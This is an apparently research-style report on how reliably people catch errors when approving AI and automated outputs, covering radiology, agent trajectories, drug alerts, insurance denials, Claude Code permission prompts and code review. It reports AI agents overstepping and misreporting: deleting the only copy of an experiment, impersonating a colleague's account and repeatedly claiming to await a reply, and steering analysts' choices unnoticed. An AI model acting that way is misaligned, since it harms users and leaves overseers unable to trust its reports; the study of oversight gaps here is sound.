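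The readers did not always follow the system. On 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked as suspicious, their false alarm rate fell from 79% to 61%, whereas simply copying the system would have raised it. The readers detected fewer cancers and also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that they applied a stricter criterion, perhaps because they expected the system to point out any cancer. Everyone did the two rounds in the same order, so the readers may also have become stricter for some other reason. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the work as a pilot study.

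Other recent experiments found smaller or more uneven effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI.

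*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked medical experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue samples before and after they saw an AI's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, the experts abandoned a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, so the 7% can't be compared with the figures from mammography. Making their own estimate first may also have helped the experts stick to it.

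People can also recognize the right answer and still act on the wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with trainee radiologists. In 19.4% of the cases where they had categorized a breast image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still recommended the next medical step that fitted the estimate. A similar mistake in code review would be noticing that a permission check is missing and approving the change anyway because the agent's proposal sounds confident.

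Automation bias varies with who takes part and how much work it takes to correct the AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four had experts do tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Anthropic's testers have no stake in it either. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when corrections took extra work. Approving an agent's command takes one key press, but refusing it often means explaining what to do instead.

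In some settings, the benefit of good advice outweighs the harm from wrong advice. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately on average with AI support. They looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI marks the right places, but it leaves less attention for a cancer the AI has missed.

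Some of an agent's steps involve choices that are neither right nor wrong. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with a coding agent on a statistical problem. For each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started, a minor weakness given the size of the effect. Because neither option was an error, a detection rate would not measure this influence. A person could approve every step of a project and catch every error while the agent made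 most of the decisions.

### Seconds, minutes and expert readings

The experiments differ in how long people looked, how many of the items were bad and whether people had reason to expect trouble. The share of bad items given for the code experiment includes the functions with visible failures.

| What people judged | Time per judgment | Prevalence | Detection rate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
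| Dangerous commands in a coding session | – | one per session | 13.6% | Anthropic |
| Threats in a browser game | – | 34% | about 66% | Wauters |
| Unrequested actions in a simulated day | about 8 seconds | 39% | 60% | Yan |
| Silent defects in a short function | about 6 to 11 minutes | 67% | 45% | Dissanayake and colleagues |
| Cancers the AI had missed, read without AI | – | 67% | 71% | Taib and colleagues |
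| The same cancers, read with AI | about half a minute | 67% | 39% | Taib and colleagues |

Detection rates were not higher when people spent longer looking. People caught more unrequested errands in eight seconds than silent defects in several minutes, because they could recognize an errand from one sentence but had to think of the right test to find a silent defect. Giving people more time therefore helps most when they know what to look for. An expert may know what to look for and still search less thoroughly when an AI seems to have searched already.

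Anthropic's experiment had by far the lowest detection rate and was the only one in which bad items were rare. Its stakes were also low and its decisions quick and repetitive, so it's unclear how much of the low detection rate was due to rarity. Researchers could test this by varying the number of dangerous prompts while developers work on their own projects, with displayed commands that never run. They would also need to count the harmless commands that people refuse. An equivalent experiment on silent defects would take much longer. If one function in fifty had a defect and each function took six minutes to check, a participant would need about five hours to come across one defect.

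## Studies of people checking AI reasoning step by step

Researchers who train AI models have paid people to judge hundreds of thousands of individual steps of AI reasoning. Others have asked people to read long records of an AI agent's work and find where it went wrong. Most of these studies were done to collect labeled data rather than to measure how often people catch errors, but many recorded how long the work took and how often people agreed.

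### Labeling steps in math solutions

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built PRM800K, a collection of step labels for training a model to score math solutions. People gave 1,085,590 labels to steps in 101,599 solutions written by an AI model. The team kept about 800,000 labels after removing those used for quality control and those from tasks that people could not complete.

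In one problem, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the model has to find the numerator. The labeler sees the solution line by line:

1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. So 5x = 6x − 14.

The labeler marks each line positive, neutral or negative. Suppose the sixth line is "So x = 7". The first five lines are correct, but subtracting 5x from both sides of the fifth gives x = 14, so the sixth is negative. In the main phase of the project, labelers stopped at the first negative line.

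Labelers had two advantages that people who approve an agent's steps usually lack. They could see the correct answer, 14, so they knew that a solution ending in 7 contained a mistake. Mistakes were also common. In the main phase, the researchers mostly chose solutions with wrong answers, and only 13% of the solutions reached the correct answer. Across the whole collection, about 27% of the steps did not count as correct, compared with 2% in Project A.

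Before the main phase, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested labelers on 30 problems in which the researchers had already marked the steps a labeler could reasonably reject. Labelers needed 75% agreement to pass. The researchers then hid 10 to 20 more of these problems in each of ten rounds of labeling and dropped people whose work fell below an acceptable standard. The hidden problems served as planted errors, but the researchers report only the pass mark and not how well the labelers did, so a detection rate can't be calculated. Given the pass mark, they seem to have expected even acceptable labelers to differ from their own answers fairly often.

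Some of those differences may have been about the labeling standard rather than the math. Under the instructions, even a correct step was labeled negative if its calculations were not easy to verify. An earlier project on grade-school math, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), had two people compare each solution with a reference solution and mark the first major mistake. The researchers reported some error rates as ranges because the rates depended on whether one person's objection was enough or both had to agree.

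In some newer projects, a model labels the steps and people check a sample. For *PRO-Step* (2026), the research team checked 50 records by hand and agreed with 84% of the model's step labels. That figure does not show whether the people or the model were wrong about the other 16%.

### Finding the faulty step in an agent's record

A person can check a line of algebra against the lines above it, but to judge a step in an agent's record, they may have to open the web page the agent read and work out whether the page lacked the information or the agent overlooked it.

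Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked three experts to find the decisive mistake in each of 184 failed runs. The decisive mistake was the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. The work took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. The experts knew that every run had failed, but they were still unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, depending on the expert. They settled these by discussion, so the final labels don't show how often the experts would have agreed independently.

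Looking for every error takes longer. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), people labeled all the errors in 148 runs. Labeling took 30 to 40 minutes per run, and four rounds of checking raised the total to nearly two hours per run. In a review of 63 runs, checkers changed the labels on about 5.5% of the steps (single calls to a model or a tool). The team took this as a sign of high agreement, but only 29% of all steps contained an error, so the number of changes equaled almost a fifth of the number of faulty steps. The checkers were also revising existing labels, which probably made them less likely to disagree than if they had started from scratch.

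Some problems remained after all four rounds. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the annotators marked related errors in inconsistent places and sometimes gave reasons that contradicted the text they had marked.

Other teams had more than one person label the same runs independently. They measured agreement with κ (kappa), which is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two people looked for the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs. In *CodeTracer* (2026), people identified the step critical to the failure, and a second person labeled 15% of the runs. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people judged each of the 1,373 steps in 50 failed runs. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), people also judged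 whether the agent had completed the whole task.

| What people judged | Agreement (κ) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the agent completed the task | 0.77 to 0.88 | *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* |
| Whether a run contains a mistake | 0.77 | Rahman and colleagues |
| Which step is the first mistake | 0.73 | Rahman and colleagues |
| Which step is critical to the failure | 0.73 | *CodeTracer* |
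| Which steps are wrong | 0.54 | *TRAJDEBUG* |

The studies used different tasks and slightly different versions of κ, so small differences in agreement mean little. Agreement was lowest when people had to find all the wrong steps, even though the annotators had practiced on other runs and had to give a specific reason for each error they reported. Of these tasks, this is the most similar to approving an agent's work piece by piece. High agreement would not prove that people were right, since they may all miss the same faults.

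When almost every item is good, people can agree on nearly everything and still disagree about many of the bad ones. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two reviewers accepted or rejected 500 diagrams of how a fault had spread through a computer system. They agreed on 97.4% of their decisions, but their agreement corrected for chance (κ) was only 0.59. One accepted 96.8% and the other 96.6%, which means they rejected 16 and 17 diagrams if each made one decision per diagram. They had only 10 rejections in common, so each accepted about four in ten of the diagrams the other rejected. If all the rejections were correct and the reviewers' misses were independent, each caught about 60% of the bad diagrams.

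*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) reports 17,428 judgments by researchers on small pieces of automated analysis, with two people judging each piece. They disagreed on 604 pieces, about 7%. Since most pieces were correct, those disagreements could involve a large share of the incorrect ones.

People may also blame a step that comes after the original error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude reread 88 of the runs that Zhang's experts had labeled and look for the earliest fault that led to the failure. In 37 runs, Claude chose an earlier step than the experts had, usually because the agent's plan or list of facts already contained a wrong assumption and the step the experts blamed only acted on it. The experts were not necessarily wrong, because Claude and the experts used different definitions, and Wang and colleagues had no independent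 human labels to compare with Claude's. But a person who approves steps as they come would need to catch the assumption when it first appears, before anything has visibly failed.

### Judging an answer from the steps behind it

People can also read an agent's steps to decide whether its final answer is right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three 12-person studies of this with an agent that browses the web.

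In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The agent failed to find the youth price in six attempts and estimated it instead. Only three of the six people noticed, although they could read every step.

The second study compared three types of summary of the agent's work. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They also spent the longest on wrong answers with the checklist, about nine minutes on average. The ranking is uncertain because each type of summary was tested on its own set of tasks, only two of which had wrong answers.

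People often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. An agent can visit the right website, open the right page and then misread one number, and a flowchart of those actions will look fine. In the third study, people used a new display based on the checklist. They found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

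### How much human review a target requires

Reading every record may cost too much, so a company might have people review only the cases where the agent's confidence is low. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much review this would take for 16 AI systems and 750 questions about medical records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence rating, and a person would review the answer if the rating was below a chosen threshold.

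Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but only 29.6% of the second's, presumably because the second system's confidence ratings were a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

The calculation combines the cases that nobody reviews with those that people do:

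reliability = share accepted × accuracy on those cases + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

The study assumed the reviewers' success rate, since no clinicians reviewed its cases, and that rate can determine whether the system meets its target. Suppose people review 30% of the cases and the system is right on 78% of the others. Overall reliability is 83% if the reviewers get 95% of their cases right, but 73%, which misses the target, if they get 60% right. Chatrath and colleagues also count whole cases, and a reviewer who gets the final answer right may still miss a faulty step in the reasoning.

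### Judges who see only one piece

In most of these studies, people could look at the whole record, but in a very large project each checker might see only a small part. Ought, the research organization that argued for supervising process rather than outcomes, tested an extreme version of this and reported the results in 2020. People wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews. Each judge then saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps.

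The judges caught some of the arguments for false claims because one step looked implausible. But only a small share of the valid arguments passed, because a step that makes sense in context can look doubtful without it. If judges wrongly reject 10% of good steps and an argument passes only when all eight of its steps do, only 43% of valid arguments will pass. Someone using this method on an agent's work would have to redo a lot of good work or tell the judges to be more lenient, which would let more errors through.

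### Errors between pieces

Some errors appear only when steps are combined. Suppose step 212 of a software project adds a function that returns the delivery charge in cents, and step 1,340 adds that charge to an order total in dollars. Each step does what its description says, and a careful person could approve both, but a customer would pay $499 for a delivery that should cost $4.99. A project of 2,000 steps contains almost two million pairs of steps, too many for anyone to compare.

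Real agents make similar mistakes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) includes a run in which an agent says a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step showed that the book was not there. The statement looks harmless to anyone who has not read the earlier step.

In a longer example from Wang and colleagues, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. Renaming an account and sending a message are ordinary actions, so a checker would have to know that the task did not call for a new name and notice who received the message to see the problem.

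Sometimes the record of an agent's steps doesn't contain the information a checker needs. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The build succeeded, and the run counted as solved. But the agent had deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, losing weeks of computation. A person asked to approve the deletion could have prevented this only by finding out what was in the directory.

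Testing whether people catch such errors is hard because planted errors may contain clues that they were planted. Xu and Gao studied 311 runs of a text-game agent, each with one error inserted by other researchers. A simple program that examined the words of each step in isolation found the faulty step in every run. People might not notice the same clues, and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, found only 59% of the errors. Still, a checker could score well on planted errors like these without comparing any steps. A better test would use pairs of steps that are each correct alone, as in the delivery example.

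### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics and some software, a program can do the step-by-step checking, so nobody has to read the steps. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. Its accuracy does not decline over a long proof or when errors are rare. It also checks that the steps fit together, so a proof cannot establish one result and then use a different version of it elsewhere.

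A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, dividing one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) by another rounds the result down, so 2/5 is 0. If someone carelessly writes the equation from the fraction problem, x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, for natural numbers, they can prove that both x = 14 and x = 4 satisfy it, because 14/35 and 4/5 also round down to 0. Both proofs are valid, but the statement no longer describes the original problem.

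Similar gaps can occur in software. If the formal requirement for a sorting program is only that its output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The requirement omits that the output must contain the same items as the input. Checking each step of a proof that the program meets the requirement would not reveal this omission, because every step is correct.

Formal proof thus replaces thousands of small judgments with a few harder ones about the statement and every definition it relies on. It works only when someone can say precisely what counts as correct, which is hard for much of what agents do, such as writing a tactful email or choosing a worthwhile experiment. People can test a statement by trying to prove things that should be false. If they could prove that x = 4 solves the fraction problem, for example, something would be wrong with the statement.

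## Records and surveys of approval in everyday work

Doctors dismiss drug warnings, insurers sign denials and programmers merge code every day, and computers record most of these decisions. The records show how people behave outside experiments, but they rarely show which decisions were wrong. Drug warnings are a partial exception, because researchers can judge from the patient's file whether the doctor was right.

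### Drug-safety alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, the software may warn that it interacts badly with another drug or could harm a patient with weak kidneys. The doctor then changes the order or overrides the alert. Overriding a correct alert is a miss, even though the doctor didn't have to search for the problem.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, from 2009 to 2011. Prescribers overrode 60% of them. Researchers examined 496 of the overrides and judged 68% appropriate. The others put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and other harm.

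The record was worse for alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 78% of 4,120 alerts over three years, and that only 29% of the 289 overrides the researchers checked were appropriate.

Neither study reports a detection rate, but the counts allow a rough estimate. If every alert the prescribers heeded was correct and the overrides the researchers checked were typical, prescribers in the first study would have stopped about 9,900 bad orders and let through about 4,700, a detection rate of 68%. In the second study they would have stopped about 900 and let through about 2,300, a detection rate of 28%. The difference between these detection rates is much larger than the difference between the override rates, which were 60% and 78%.

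Both assumptions are doubtful. Some of the alerts that prescribers followed were probably wrong, which would make the true detection rates lower. The checked overrides were also not a random sample, because the first study took eight from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates.

Prescribers who saw more kidney alerts also overrode a larger share of them. The 544 who saw 20 or fewer overrode 70% on average, while the 40 who saw more than 20 overrode 90.5%. Fatigue could explain this, but the study compared different people rather than following the same people over time. Prescribers who see many alerts may already know about their patients' kidney problems, which would make more of the alerts redundant.

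Logs can also make people look more careful than they were. According to *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, many doctors who heeded an alert later placed the same order again, so the researchers counted an order as an override if the patient received the identical prescription within 48 hours. Similarly, a developer might refuse an agent's command and approve it ten minutes later, and a simple count would include the refusal as a caught mistake.

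Watching doctors at work avoids some of these problems, but the samples are much smaller. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*).

### Denials signed in batches

Records sometimes show that people could not have examined what they approved. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. A Cigna program checked each claim against a list of tests and treatments that the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the claim did not match, the program marked it for denial and a company doctor signed off. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2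 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of work. Former employees said that Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had handled. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that requiring doctors to review each denial would have meant hiring many more of them.

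Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It said these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

If the documents and former employees are right, this was rubber-stamping, but the records don't show how many of the denials were wrong. The program may have applied Cigna's rules correctly most of the time. Successful appeals would undercount the mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal and some patients would pay the bill instead. One patient, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

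### Browser security warnings

People heed many of the security warnings they see. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections, but 70% of Chrome's.

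Warnings about insecure connections often result from a harmless mistake by the website's owner, so continuing may have been the right choice. The browser data did not show which sites were dangerous. Firefox could also remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome at the time repeated the warning on later visits, which may explain part of the gap between the browsers. The results at least show that many ordinary users will stop when a warning is rare and clearly about danger, but most permission prompts from a coding agent are neither rare nor clearly about danger.

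### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. The company suspects that many users approve by reflex. This is plausible, because the 1,053 testers in its experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

But Anthropic also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Someone who reads every prompt carefully would approve those too, so the 97% fits either explanation.

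Anthropic points out that users say no much more often when Claude presents a plan before starting work, rejecting 39% of plans. Many users are therefore willing to say no, but a rejected plan need not contain an error, since the user may prefer another design or want to add a requirement. A plan is also written in ordinary language and can shape hours of work, whereas a command to run the tests leaves little to disagree with. These differences must explain part of the gap between 39% and 3%, but nobody knows how much of it is due to inattention.

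A better test would compare how often users approve commands that Anthropic's automatic classifier flags as dangerous with how often they approve other commands. If people read the prompts, they should approve the flagged commands far less often. Anthropic could probably run this comparison on its existing logs, although the classifier's mistakes would affect the result.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets Claude run certain commands without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger. The share of users with standing rules was growing by about five percentage points every five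 weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

A standing rule that approves one harmless command can be sensible, since reading the same command for the fiftieth time protects nobody and the rule reduces safety only slightly. A rule that approves all Python programs is riskier, because with one decision the user accepts thousands of future actions they have never seen.

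The approval rate covers only the prompts that users answered, so it leaves out these unseen actions. If people mostly write rules for routine commands, the prompts they still see should be riskier on average, and the approval rate should fall. Instead, Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in March and 97% in August. This rise is weak evidence against the idea that people approve so much only because the prompts are harmless. Newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands, and Anthropic does not say whether it calculated both figures in the same way.

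Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, assessing how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The share was 2.4% in auto mode, where a classifier replaces the prompts.

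If the model graded the sessions correctly, people do miss serious mistakes in practice. The flagged sessions were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The comparison with auto mode is also uncertain, because Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and people may therefore have chosen manual approval for the sessions in which an accident would do the most damage.

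Reports of accidents have a similar limitation. People rarely post about the times they refused a bad command, so the reports can't give a miss rate. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from wiped drives to security flaws that nobody had yet exploited. They judged that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80 of these, users had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (some cases involved both). This suggests that better-worded prompts would have prevented only a minority of the accidents, since many of the users had stopped seeing prompts.

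### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Developers who used AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180% but their releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, attribute the gap to human bottlenecks in later stages of production. Code review is a plausible bottleneck, but release counts don't measure how well people review.

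*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined code review at a mid-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By the end of the study, output per developer had roughly doubled, and about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written.

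The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and soon after the officer's announcement they covered more pull requests than people did.

| Share of pull requests | Early in the period | Late in the period |
| --- | --- | --- |
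| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed automatically | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share approved without any comment rose from about 56% to about 69%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful reviews and handled the extra work by clicking "approve". This is only an inference, because a reviewer can also read a change closely, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment.

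Reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient towards AI. He and colleagues compared AI-labeled pull requests with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. After the announcement, the AI-labeled ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. So the fall in commented reviews probably came more from the volume of work than from trust in AI.

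Careful review did not get faster either. Before the rush, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That cut-off peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the same cut-off peaked near 66 hours and then fell, mainly because more of them were merged without a commented review.

### Whether steady reverts mean steady quality

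A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, whereas they should have become more common if thinner review had let through many more serious faults. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that many defects and maintainability problems do not lead to reverts.

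That cautious reading seems right, but a real loss of checking is still possible. Suppose human review catches a third of the faulty changes it examines, roughly the share of main-code bugs that reviewers found in the experiment by Spadini and colleagues. About 70% of faulty changes would get through if people reviewed 89% of all changes, and about 77% if they reviewed 68%. The number of faults reaching the product would rise by only a tenth, even without any help from automated reviewers. A rise that small would be hard to see in monthly revert rates.

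Steady reverts are poor evidence that people had been reviewing well. If human review had caught nearly every fault, skipping it for an extra fifth of the changes would have caused obvious trouble, unless the automated reviewers caught those faults instead. Reverts could have stayed steady because automated review was good or because human review had never caught much, and nobody can tell which without known faults in the code.

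Reverts also require someone to notice a fault and choose to undo the whole change. A defect with no obvious symptoms may stay in the product for months. Developers who can have an AI write a repair in minutes may prefer to fix the fault and keep the rest of the change.

The bug fixes show some sign of this. The researchers estimate that by April 2026, developers who adopted AI opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers could not see the company's issue tracker, so they don't know whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. AI tools also write more consistent titles than people do, which makes fixes easier to count.

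A closer check found nothing alarming. In the week after merging an AI-labeled change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests they were busier in general. The check could not link a bug fix to the change that caused the bug.

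The merge rate is even less informative. It fell from 91% to 85% as human review declined, though one might expect laxer review to raise it. Some pull requests never merge because the people who opened them abandon them, which is easier to do when an AI wrote the code.

### Conflicting trends on GitHub

Studies of public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, disagree about whether people are checking AI-written code less. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents over up to seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Many reviews contain only comments, so this is not the share of pull requests accepted. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01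 per review in each person's earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their latest tenth.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because the reviewers who became more approving also reduced their comments the most. They argue that someone who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code just as closely. But the number of comments depends on the problems reviewers find as well as the effort they make. If the agents' code improved, a reviewer who read every line would also approve more and comment less. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality.

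Approvals of human-written pull requests fell over the same months, which makes a general drift towards leniency unlikely. But this is equally consistent with agents improving and with reviewers getting used to them. Reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. Most of that is time in a queue, so it doesn't show whether they spent more or less time reading.

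Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that human review of agents' pull requests had become more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests in their sample had received no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen towards the rate for human-written ones, which had held steady at about 14%. They see this as the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found, but the two findings could both be true if more changes now get a human review while the average review has become lighter.

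The count also depends on who qualifies as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had assigned the agent the task. That developer didn't write the code and might judge it more objectively than an author would, or might be just as keen to merge it. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work is independently reviewed more often than human work if this developer counts as independent, and less often if not.

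### What reviewers say about their own work

Logs record what reviewers did but not how closely they read, and one way to find out is to ask them. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, then surveyed others in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses. Most questions went to only some of the respondents, and each question comparing the present with the time before AI wrote code was answered by about 240 to 320 people.

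| Compared with before AI-written code | More often, or agreed | Less often, or disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| Felt more mentally drained by reviewing | 56% | 24% |
| Had less patience and focus for reviewing | 53% | 19% |
| Author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
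| Code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |

One interviewee said of rushed colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another said that many people rubber-stamp pull requests. The researchers had chosen most of the interviewees for their heavy review loads, so these reviewers' experience was probably worse than average. However, 47% of survey respondents said that descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before, while only 20% said this happened more often.

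The survey's response rate was 9%, and people who were fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also had to compare their current work with what they remembered from before AI. Still, their answers fit the company records that He and colleagues analyzed, in which reviews with comments became rarer as the load grew.

These answers don't measure how many faults reviewers miss. Tired reviewers may still catch as many faults as before, as the English radiologists more or less did late in their sessions. Others may feel fine but miss more without knowing it, like the confident participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. If reviewers are often unaware of what they miss, the 47% could underestimate how many have become worse at catching faults.

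"Less thorough" may also partly reflect a division of labor between reviewers and automated tools. In the survey, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards larger questions such as design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees said that automated tools could deal with small errors first. Reviewers who leave small errors to the tools are reading less thoroughly on purpose, which does no harm as long as the tools catch those errors.

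In a separate part of the survey, 78% of respondents said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made their reviews worse. But 54% said that AI-written comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% said that after relying on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. People who used AI for reviewing did not find it easier to keep up with the volume, perhaps because those with the most to review were the most likely to use it.

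A company could learn more by comparing how thorough reviewers say they are with the faults later found in the changes they approved. Newman and colleagues could not do this because their survey was anonymous, though anonymity probably made people more willing to admit skimming.

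## Trials of second checkers, planted errors and workload limits

An employer whose reviewers miss too many faults can have a second person check the same work, plant known faults to keep people alert, or limit how much each person checks. The evidence is strongest for second checkers, but much of the benefit can disappear if the second checker knows the first one's answer or if the two rely on each other.

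### Two people screening abstracts

Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020) measured how much a second person helps when researchers sort abstracts for a systematic review (*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*). They recruited 280 people through Cochrane Crowd, an online platform for sorting medical research, and randomly assigned them abstracts on a drug topic or a public health topic. The participants made 24,942 decisions about 2,000 abstracts, about 12 per abstract. The researchers took the correct answers from two published reviews.

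One screener found 86.6% of the relevant studies, and two found 97.5%. If their misses had been unrelated, two screeners would have found 98.2%, so they missed the same studies only slightly more often than chance would predict. The trial randomly assigned abstracts to people but did not randomly assign people to work alone or in pairs, so the figure for two people probably shows what a second screener adds when neither relies on the other.

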